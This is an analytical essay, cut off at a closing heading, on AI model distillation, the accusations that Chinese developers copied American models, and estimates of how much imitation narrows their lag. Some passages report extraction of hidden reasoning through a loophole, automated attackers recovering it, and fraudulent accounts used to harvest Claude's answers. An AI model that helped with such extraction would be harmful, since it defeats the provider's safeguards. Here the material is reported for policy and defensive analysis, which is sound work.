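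In on-policy distillation, the student model writes an answer and the teacher model gives its own probabilities for each token. The student thus learns to recover from its own mistakes, which rarely appear in the teacher's solutions. Generating new answers throughout training takes a lot of computation, but *Fast and Effective On-Policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) reports that correcting only the beginning of each answer worked as well and reduced computation by a factor of 2 to 40.

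| Variant | What the student learns from | Access to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | The probability of every possible token | Its weights, or all its output probabilities |
| Fine-tuning on answers | Written answers | Ordinary customer access |
| Reasoning traces | The written steps towards an answer | Customer access, if the traces are visible |
| Grading | Scores for the student's answers | Ordinary customer access |
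| On-policy distillation | The teacher's probabilities for the student's text | Its weights, or a service that scores supplied text |

### Replacing trial and error

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because most of it goes into attempts that teach the model little. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Many of them were thousands of tokens long. During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

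Each attempt earns a reward r, mainly for a correct final answer, and DeepSeek's algorithm compares it with the other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries will fail all 16 attempts 85% of the time. A teacher's solution gives the student a correct path straight away, with a target for every token instead of one reward at the end.

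Somebody still has to do the trial and error once. Hindustan Times reports that American developers now spend more than half of their computing resources on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024. A follower that distils their models pays only for the text those models generate and a comparatively short training run.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tested how much of the gain from reinforcement learning a model can get by training on another model's answers. They started with a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, which scored 62.6% on a test of 500 problems. A version of it with additional reinforcement learning scored 74.8%. Fine-tuning the original on that version's answers raised its score to 74.2%, nearly all of the gain. Fine-tuning it on its own correct answers raised its score to only 63.4%,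 so the improvement came from the better model's answers, not simply from more training.

### Style or ability?

Researchers were much more pessimistic in 2023, when several groups had announced cheap models that seemed almost as good as ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Much of it came from conversations that ChatGPT's users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared these models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

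On benchmarks, however, training on the broad collection of conversations did not improve the models' factual knowledge, coding or problem-solving, and more data sometimes made them worse. The student models had learned to write confident, well-organised answers, and the crowd workers missed many of the errors. Starting from a larger model helped far more than adding imitation data. Narrow imitation also worked well. Training on about 6,000 examples of one kind of factual question brought a student close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that task.

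Later experiments used stronger starting models and reasoning traces, and tested the students on problems with checkable answers. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and had DeepSeek R1 write one solution to each. They kept even the wrong solutions, about 15% of the total, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the full set five times over. For comparison, they tested three models that other teams had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning alone, on 8,000 to 57,000 problems (scores in per cent):

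| Test | Base model | Best of the three RL models | Distilled on 920 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 50.6 | 61.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| HMMT February 2025 (school mathematics) | 1.9 | 20.9 | 34.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 34.9 | 57.7 | 60.0 |
| MATH500 (varied mathematics) | 70.1 | 90.7 | 93.8 |

The distilled model copied R1's style. It often wrote words such as "wait" and "perhaps", and its AIME 2024 answers were 12 times as long as the base model's. But style alone cannot explain why it solved so many more problems that have a single correct answer. When Hu and colleagues stopped it from using those words, its scores fell only somewhat. It also improved at science after training only on mathematics.

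DeepSeek used far more data, fine-tuning six Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples. Hindustan Times cites a study, published by the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, in which a small DeepSeek model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. These two scores do not show how well the small model would have done with reinforcement learning instead. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* compares the two methods on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning alone and 72.6% after distillation.

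Hu and colleagues reached 61.2% with the same base model and only 920 examples. DeepSeek used about 870 times as many and scored 11 points higher, although its examples also covered other subjects and the two test set-ups may have differed. The first few hundred solutions evidently produce most of the improvement, probably because they teach the student model to use knowledge it already has. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) describes another small-data experiment, in which a model called s1 learned from 1,000 traces and beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. But Hu and colleagues point out that s1 began from a version of Qwen that had probably already undergone some reinforcement learning.

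Researchers disagree about whether distillation teaches a student model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. To test this, they let a model try each problem many times and count the problems it solves at least once. Kim and colleagues gave their models 256 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem. The 1.5-billion-parameter base model solved 56.7%, while a version DeepSeek had distilled from R1 solved 70.0%. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found a similar effect and attributed it to reasoning patterns the student learned from its teacher.

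Kim and colleagues checked this explanation by training a student only on problems it could already solve occasionally. The student picked up the teacher's way of reasoning and did better on first attempts (68% against 60%), but given many attempts, it solved no more problems than before. They conclude that a student can solve new problems only if the teacher's answers also contain new knowledge. Their experiment separates the two explanations better, but it covers only mathematics and very small models.

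This is more consistent with the 2023 result than it may seem. Imitation can quickly improve how a model uses its knowledge, but adding broad knowledge takes far more data or a better starting model. A follower therefore still needs a strong pretrained model, either its own or one with open weights from another developer. Anthropic also says that the teacher's safeguards do not transfer through distillation.

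### What companies and governments have documented

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives much larger numbers:

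| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The total is well over 180 million exchanges in five months. Part of the increase since February may reflect better detection. If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total about 300 billion tokens, 2,000 times the largest training set that Gudibande and colleagues used. That would be only 1% of the text Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5.

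Alibaba mainly wanted reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Anthropic says Alibaba used them to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Z.ai had Claude clean up traces Z.ai had already collected, judge its models' answers and write training tasks. Alibaba also used Claude to work on its software and research new model designs, which didn't involve training on Claude's answers.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much training data a developer obtained. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. Anthropic knows that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges, but any that a developer didn't save would add to the total without providing training data. The totals also leave out conversations that developers bought from resellers, as SenseTime did.

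The White House warned in an April memo that distillation let foreign developers release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

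On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published the most detailed government accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. They also described DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost as misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data.

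Some details are hard to reconcile with release dates. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of them came out after R1, and some, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek may have used the models released after R1 for later versions of its own models, but they cannot explain how well R1 performed in January 2025. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out less than seven weeks before K3, so its answers probably affected only the last stages of K3's training.

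Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for a November 2026 report, which The Straits Times carried as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 in 2024, had another OpenAI model translate them, and produced 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. In another, Alibaba used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer said the approach is attractive because a developer pays for a difficult answer once and can then reuse it.

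These researchers described their methods openly, so the documents are good evidence that distillation is routine in China. The documents are much weaker evidence of how much the leading Chinese models depend on it. Chinese models also sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but they could have learned this from conversations people have posted online.

### Denials and the legal position

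China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' accusation baseless the next day. Its statement, translated in full in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026), mostly defends distillation as normal and does not address the specific campaigns. The ministry accused Washington of double standards, saying American companies distil Chinese models too, and objected to terms of use that exclude customers by country. China's embassy in Washington also rejected the charges, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment from the Associated Press (*China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026).

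The ministry is right that distillation is standard practice, but the dispute is over copying a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method that leading developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of its own reasoning models, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that this improved V3's results in mathematics and programming.

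Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without permission. A customer who violates these terms breaches a contract, which is hard to enforce against a company in another country. Using false identities or stolen payment cards to get access is fraud, whatever the customer does with the answers. Copyright gives developers little protection, because American law requires a human author and a model's answers generally have none. Developers might have a stronger case that their models' hidden reasoning traces are trade secrets.

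American officials have threatened penalties without saying exactly what conduct would bring them. In July, Bessent threatened sanctions only for covert distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft. When American officials raised the issue in Chengdu the same month, their Chinese counterparts said they were open to acting against such theft but made no concrete commitments. Some Chinese developers have since asked their regulator what they may do with foreign models' output, according to The Straits Times.

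Many people had little sympathy for Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that the company had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books in its training data. The settlement is relevant to whether the complaint is fair, but it doesn't change whether the copying took place. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic has since strengthened its defences and says they have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, at a possible cost of 5 to 7% of its revenue.

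### Stolen secrets and weights

A follower that stole the leader's weights would have the model itself, without paying to train it and without the loss of ability that comes with distillation. It would still need enough chips to run the model, and the weights would not give it the training data or the experience of the people who built the model. Stolen code and research notes would reveal more about the leader's methods, but the follower would have to pay for its own training run.

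According to CNN, Google's security researchers reported in September 2026 that hackers were targeting "proprietary AI models and source code". Their report does not show that any developer has built a model from stolen weights. American officials often call distillation theft, but their September advisory is about answers that Chinese companies collected from models in public use.

Theft could also give a follower a model that the leader has not released. Distillation normally cannot do this, because the follower has to be able to send the model questions. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview, which it never opened to the general public.

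## How much of the narrowing between leaders and followers is due to imitation?

Chinese developers copy American ones on a large scale, but the scale of the copying does not show how far behind they would be without it. If the present lag is L months and imitation saves the follower X months, the lag without imitation would be L + X. Evaluators can estimate L from test scores, but nobody can observe X, because that would require seeing how Chinese developers would have progressed without American models to imitate.

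How much of the narrowing is due to imitation depends partly on what followers would do if they couldn't distil from leaders' models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) draws on experience at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils from other models. Beren thinks Chinese developers could pay experts in China for training data of similar quality, and that they distil mainly because experts cost far more and take longer. If so, losing access to distilled data would slow them by less than the full value of that data, and imitation explains correspondingly less of the narrowing.

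Distillation is only one kind of imitation. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind another faces less wind. For example, leading developers pay a premium for new datasets and practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and a follower that waits a few months can buy the same material for much less. ChinaTalk therefore suspects X is larger than the estimates for distillation alone.

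Most of the narrowing on the ECI had happened by January 2025. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore came before the campaigns that Anthropic has documented, although some Chinese developers were already training on OpenAI's output. We still need to explain why developers with so much less computing power haven't fallen further behind since then.

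### Why counting messages does not help

Anthropic's counts of the exchanges that Chinese developers collected are the best-known evidence of copying, but they are weak evidence of how much of the narrowing is due to imitation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February 2026, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek R1. If most of the benefit comes from the first few billion tokens, a campaign ten times as large may add little.

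More data can even make the student model worse, and Interconnects mentions many cases in which a particular teacher's output unexpectedly did so. A developer has to experiment to find out which outputs help, so two developers with the same number of messages may gain very different amounts.

The student also needs its own reinforcement learning, and Interconnects points out that another model's attempts cannot replace the student's. Beren likewise describes distilled data as mostly a starting point and attributes the big improvements to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. But a good starting point can help a lot, because it lets the student avoid many useless attempts.

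### Estimates based on computing power

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap between leaders and followers could almost double without distillation. Hindustan Times, which quotes Khan, puts the current gap at three to six months, so distillation could be shortening it by nearly the same amount.

The most detailed estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, and ChinaTalk explains the method. The top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then uses evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1 to estimate that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

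80,000 Hours expresses the same result in chips: distillation helps Chinese developers as much as having four times as many. The two versions agree if every doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months. An advantage of 16 times is four doublings, so each is worth 3.25 months, and four times as many chips is two doublings, or 6.5 months. The estimate changes considerably with the assumed value of distillation:

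| Distillation is worth | Months it saves | Lag without it, if the lag is now 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the compute | 3.25 | 9.75 months |
| 4 times the compute | 6.5 | 13 months |
| 8 times the compute | 9.75 | 16.25 months |

The experimental evidence is not enough to choose between these rows. Epoch AI examined the Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 and found that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed several-fold on GPQA-Diamond but at least a hundredfold on a mathematics benchmark. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training method. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, but doubts that it can do so tenfold.

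IFP's estimate also credits distillation with the entire difference between the 13-month lag predicted from compute and the measured lag of about 6.5 months. If Chinese developers also benefit from hiring, published methods or clever engineering, either distillation shortens the lag by less than 6.5 months or compute alone would have put them more than 13 months behind.

The difference between the predicted and measured lags is uncertain. If the American advantage were 8 times instead of 16, the predicted lag would be 9.75 months, and only 3.25 months would need explaining. The measured lag may also be too short. *How far behind are open models* puts open models eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks, which, with an advantage of 16 times, would leave three to five months for all the explanations combined to cover.

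The published estimates are not independent of each other. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours both repeat IFP's figure, and Khan co-led a report that IFP published in August 2026. That report says countering distillation could add about seven months to the American lead, and attributes the number to "a US industry estimate". American AI companies want the government's help against distillation, so they have a reason to favour a high figure.

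Interconnects does not consider distillation crucial to what Chinese developers achieve after pretraining, and doubts that anyone can easily measure its effect in months. The compute estimates do show that an effect of several months is plausible, but the evidence cannot support a figure as precise as 6.5 months.

### Resemblance and speed

Hindustan Times reports that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones. This is good evidence that their training data included text from American models or text much like it, but weak evidence about ability. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, 920 solutions were enough to give a Qwen model R1's style. Models can also grow alike because their developers buy data from the same suppliers, or because the internet is full of text from ChatGPT and Claude.

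A better test would be whether the Chinese models that most resemble Claude also improve fastest at the things Claude does well. If distillation matters a great deal, models that a developer trains after losing access to Claude should resemble it less and improve more slowly at those things.

scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation by looking for an unnatural acceleration. Since some time between August and October 2025, Moonshot and Z.ai have improved faster than American developers on Artificial Analysis's index, despite having less compute and data. Scores on that index cannot exceed 100, which slows whoever is already near the top, but correcting for this did not remove the effect.

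scaling01 doesn't consider this a particularly good estimate. Moonshot and Z.ai are the two fastest-improving Chinese developers, so their results may partly reflect bets that happened to work. The acceleration is also much less clear on the ECI, where Moonshot has been improving slightly more slowly than OpenAI, and Z.ai much more slowly than Anthropic. If distillation had made these models better in general, both scales should show it.

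It is also unclear why copying would produce a faster pace. A developer that only copied would match American developers' progress some months later, at the same speed. To go faster, it would have to copy more than before or improve in some other way.

### Other reasons why a follower might keep up

Chinese developers have made important discoveries of their own. AI Under Heaven, a newsletter about Chinese AI, credits them with leading the world in research on model efficiency. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, for example, reduces the memory a model needs by compressing what it stores about earlier text. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognise the Chinese innovations as genuine.

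Efficiency gains narrow a gap only if they help the follower more than the leader. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American developers can use them too. Epoch AI sees little reason to expect developers with less compute to make discoveries faster, because they can run fewer experiments. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, produced many of the largest advances, including reasoning models.

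China can follow closely because it has many good researchers. According to 80,000 Hours, a growing number of the top researchers who took their first degrees in China stay there to work. But the best American companies can outbid Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. The supply of good researchers also changes slowly, so it explains a steady lag better than a sudden improvement.

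Chinese developers also use more American chips than appear in export figures, since they can rent them abroad. ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and Tencent has a deal to rent chips from Oracle. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. IFP's ratio of 16 already includes chips that Chinese developers rent abroad, but if it missed some, Chinese developers would look more dependent on distillation than they are.

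A level of capability is also easier to reach once someone else has reached it. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little public information was available. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the compute needed to match an existing model may fall 60-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's present model in about eight months, with no further help.

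That would explain the whole lag, but a reader of the post objected that the result depends mainly on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Some of the models that later matched them with less compute may also have learned from stronger ones, in which case the 60-fold figure already includes the effect of distillation. Epoch AI adds that MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so knowing where the frontier is evidently hasn't spared them most of the experimentation.

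Finally, part of the narrowing may not be real. Interconnects thinks Chinese developers' approach to benchmarks makes them look a little closer than they are. This is hard to separate from distillation, because distilled models may also be more likely to do well on a particular set of benchmarks and worse elsewhere, as Epoch AI suspects.

### Does Kimi K3's weakness at hacking reveal its teacher?

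In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to improve Kimi K3. According to ignacyr's *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, Moonshot replied that the 37 days between the two releases were too few to train such a model. This is a good answer to the claim that K3 owes most of its ability to Fable 5, but Moonshot could still have distilled earlier Claude models.

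The Decoder saw possible evidence of distillation in K3's hacking scores, which were much weaker than its programming scores. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks, so a dataset collected from Claude would contain few examples of such help.

Other results don't fit this explanation well. K3 also trailed badly on the hardest FrontierMath problems, although Claude does not refuse to do mathematics. Z.ai collected Claude's answers too, but CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking than overall. If missing examples were the main cause, it should have lagged more in hacking. Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking, which none of the benchmarks in its announcement covered.

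A controlled experiment could test The Decoder's idea. Researchers would train two copies of the same student model on equal amounts of data. The first would get Claude's ordinary answers, and the second would get those answers mixed with hacking solutions from a model with its safeguards switched off. If the second copy did far better at hacking and about as well at everything else, a lack of hacking examples would be enough to produce K3's pattern. Researchers would still need Moonshot's training records to show that this happened to K3.

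OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a similar experiment. OpenAI starts every run from the same pretrained student and measures how much more hacking ability the student gains from seeing the teacher's exact reasoning as well as its visible output. The paper also warns that harmless programming answers may teach skills that apply to attacks. The more these skills carry over, the less a shortage of hacking examples can explain K3's scores.

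### The defences and chip rules of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, American companies and the US government cut off part of what Chinese developers had been using. Anthropic and OpenAI closed a loophole, found in August, that exposed their models' hidden reasoning. Anthropic also began charging for suspected distillation requests even when Claude refuses to answer them. It says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90 to 99% less data. In OpenAI's internal tests, automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra, which has new safeguards.

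These figures do not show that Chinese developers lost 90% of the benefit. Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects, so a developer that got better at hiding its distillation would look like one that had stopped. The remaining distillation could also be enough to be useful. After a 99% cut, a campaign the size of Alibaba's would still yield 1.5 million exchanges, nearly twice the number of examples that DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. Developers also keep the data they collected earlier.

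Hiding a model's reasoning protects some abilities better than others. When Claude works as a programming agent, the customer can still see its commands and code. ChinaTalk points out that a developer can copy these, test whether the code runs, and then train its own model further with reinforcement learning. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical defences alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

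The second cut was to Chinese companies' access to chips. The Straits Times reports that Washington announced further restrictions on 16 November, and rules limiting these companies' use of chips in overseas data centres took effect three days later. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Z.ai had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and that DeepSeek was having trouble with the new defences against distillation.

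If the Chinese lag grows in 2027, the increase should not be attributed to either measure alone. They came within weeks of each other, affected many of the same developers, and may interact. IFP argues that a small student model gains less from a large teacher model, so a developer without the chips to train a large model would lose less when it can no longer distil. But distillation saves compute, so a shortage of chips makes it more valuable. The measured lag could also change because American developers were speeding up at the same time and Artificial Analysis had just changed its index.

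To separate the two effects, an evaluator could compare developers that differ in only one respect. Here are invented figures for how much each group's lag might grow over six months:

| Group of developers | Growth in lag |
|---|---|
| Distil American models and rent chips abroad | 4 months |
| Distil, but do not rent | 3 months |
| Rent, but do not distil | 1.5 months |
| Neither | 0.5 months |

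Among developers that rent chips, those that distil lose 2.5 months more than those that don't, because of the defences. The chip rule adds one month, which is how much more developers that distil lose if they also rent chips. Even developers that do neither lose half a month, which could come from faster American progress. If the two effects reinforced each other, developers that do both would lose more than four months.

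Real developers fit these groups only roughly. Moonshot belongs in the first if the White House is right that it trained K3 on Nvidia chips in Thailand. DeepSeek is moving towards the second as it switches to Huawei's chips, and ByteDance is the best candidate for the third. With one or two developers in each group, a single unusually good model could outweigh either effect, so comparing progress across subjects would be a useful check. The defences should slow progress more in mathematics, where the hidden reasoning is most of what a student can learn, than in programming, where much of the teacher's work is visible. A shortage of chips should slow progress in both.

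Training dates matter more than release dates here. A developer may have trained a model released in December 2026 on data it collected in July, using chips it rented in September. Models whose final training fell between the new defences and the chip rule would be the most informative, but only a few weeks separate the two. Evaluators would also have to give older and newer models the same held-out tests, to avoid mistaking a change in the index for a change in the lag.

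### ByteDance's ban on distillation

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, offers a comparison that does not depend on American defences. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff not to distil other companies' models. Zhang acknowledged that this was causing ByteDance to fall behind, according to Hindustan Times. His admission is notable evidence that distillation has a large effect, since a company has little to gain by saying it is falling behind. But Zhang might also prefer to blame a principled decision for a lag that has other causes.

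AI Under Heaven cites two reports on why ByteDance imposed the ban. The Information wrote that the company wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, while the Chinese outlet LatePost reported Zhang's view that copying Claude would never let ByteDance truly surpass it. According to a footnote in the newsletter, ByteDance had banned distilling closed models since 2023. If its staff obeyed that rule, the new ban stopped them only from using other developers' open-weight models, and we could learn little about the value of Claude's answers from a fall in ByteDance's position after July.

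Comparing ByteDance with Moonshot or Z.ai would be misleading for another reason. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent developers distil because they are desperate for good data, while large technology companies can use data from their other businesses. ByteDance might therefore manage without distillation much better than Moonshot could. Alibaba is a closer match because it is also a large technology company with its own data, and Anthropic accuses it of the largest distillation campaign. If Alibaba's models had been pulling ahead of ByteDance's on held-out tests before the autumn, and the gap then shrank in models Alibaba trained after losing access to Claude, that would be much better evidence of what distillation is worth than any count of messages.

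## Can a follower that imitates overtake, and what happens to it when the leader slows down?

Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, banned distillation although he accepted that it could keep narrowing the gap. According to a paraphrase translated by AI Under Heaven, he objected that ByteDance would find it difficult to truly surpass the leader this way. The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation* reports that he asked staff to give up some short-term gains for long-term goals. If Zhang is right, a follower that depends on copying moves only as fast as the leader, so a leader that slowed down would slow its followers too.

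### A simple model of leader and follower

Suppose the leader gains g points a year on some capability scale, and call the capability gap D. The follower gains r points a year from its own research. It also gains from imitation, and it gains more the further behind it is, because there is more left to copy. The simplest assumption is that imitation adds k points a year for every point of the gap. The follower's total pace is then r + kD, and the gap changes at the rate

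dD/dt = g − r − kD.

When the gap is small, imitation adds little and the leader pulls away. As the gap grows, imitation adds more, until the follower moves as fast as the leader. The gap then stops changing, so g − r − kD = 0 and

D = (g − r) / k points.

The leader needs D/g years to gain that many points, so the lag is

(g − r) / (kg) years.

The follower overtakes only if r is greater than g. Better copying (a higher k) shrinks the gap but can't turn it into a lead, because a follower that has caught up has nothing left to copy.

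The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured r or k for a real developer. The leader's pace of 15 points a year is close to the 14 ECI points a year that Epoch AI found for the frontier. With k = 2, the gap would halve about every four months if the leader stopped and the follower only copied.

| Follower's own research (r) | Leader's pace (g) | Imitation (k) | Steady gap | Lag |
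|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2 | 7.5 points | 6 months |
| 0 | 7.5 | 2 | 3.75 points | 6 months |
| 5 | 15 | 2 | 5 points | 4 months |
| 5 | 7.5 | 2 | 1.25 points | 2 months |
| 5 | 15 | 1 | 10 points | 8 months |
| 5 | 7.5 | 1 | 2.5 points | 4 months |

If the follower only copies, the leader can halve its pace and still be six months ahead. If the follower also gains 5 points a year on its own, halving the leader's pace cuts its lead from four months to two. If the leader instead keeps its pace and halves k, perhaps through better defences against distillation, its lead grows to eight months. If it does both, its lead stays at four months.

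The effect of a slowdown therefore depends on how much the follower does on its own. If the leader stopped completely, the follower with r = 5 would catch up in less than seven months and then pass it, while the pure copier would keep getting closer but never pass it.

Unfortunately, the lag alone does not reveal r. Here are three followers, all six months behind a leader that gains 15 points a year:

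| Own research (r) | Imitation (k) | If the leader's pace halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | The lag stays at 6 months |
| 5 | 1.33 | The lag falls to 3 months |
| 10 | 0.67 | The follower overtakes after about 20 months |

One way to tell them apart is to look at how the lag responded when the leader's pace changed in the past. Epoch AI describes the lag of open models as roughly constant, even though frontier progress nearly doubled in speed in 2024. A pure copier's lag would stay constant, whereas with r fixed at 5 the lag would have grown. But the followers' own research may have sped up at the same time for the same reasons, and if r and g double together, the lag doesn't change either.

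A new slowdown would also take a while to show if an evaluator reported only the lag. Six months after the leader halved its pace, the follower with r = 5 would have cut the gap from 5 points to 2.6. Its lag would still be about four months, because the leader had taken longer to gain each of its most recent points.

Imitation lets a follower that can overtake the leader do so sooner. If a follower starts 7.5 points behind and gains 18 points a year from its own research, while the leader gains 15, it draws level in two and a half years without imitation and in 11 months with k = 2. Epoch AI similarly says that a developer with little compute has a chance of overtaking only through original work, but that catching up makes it easier to leapfrog later.

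### What the equations leave out

The equations assume that every developer follows the same approach, but a new approach can make an old lead worthless. The British battleship Dreadnought, which entered service in 1906, made every existing battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. A follower that finds such an approach first can overtake the leader even if its research had produced little until then. Such breakthroughs are hard to forecast. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) gave the Soviet Union about even odds of a major breakthrough in a field such as optical computing, which might have made up for some of its weaknesses. The Soviet Union was still far behind in computers when it broke up six years later.

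Copying also takes time and chips. Epoch AI points out that even a developer that instantly understood a rival's new method would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. If that delay is fixed, it adds three months to every lag in the first table, so halving the leader's pace would cut the lag for r = 5 from seven months to five. The leader can create a similar delay by waiting three months to release each new model, as long as nobody can copy the model in the meantime.

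A follower that is short of chips may have to train a smaller model, which copies less well. In Epoch AI's figures for the models DeepSeek distilled from R1, AIME scores fall from 72.6% at 32 billion parameters to 28.9% at 1.5 billion. A chip shortage therefore lowers k as well as r.

If AI speeds up AI research, g will rise. Suppose the leader's pace doubles to 30 points a year while the follower keeps r = 5 and k = 2. The gap grows from 5 points to 12.5, but the lag only grows from four months to five. Five months at the new pace contain as much progress as ten at the old one, so the lag would understate how much the gap had grown. The leader might also keep its best research models to itself, which would lower k while g was rising.

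Researchers at Chinese developers told Hindustan Times that AI which builds its own successors may need sophisticated infrastructure that developers who rely on distillation won't have. AI Under Heaven raises the opposite concern, that a Chinese developer could distil a self-improving model and never need to copy an American one again.

The biggest simplification is probably treating r and k as independent. In practice, copying and original work use the same researchers and chips, so a developer that does more copying has less left for original work. But copying can also teach a developer how to do original work. Much of the disagreement about Chinese AI is about which effect is larger.

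### Does the American pace set the Chinese one?

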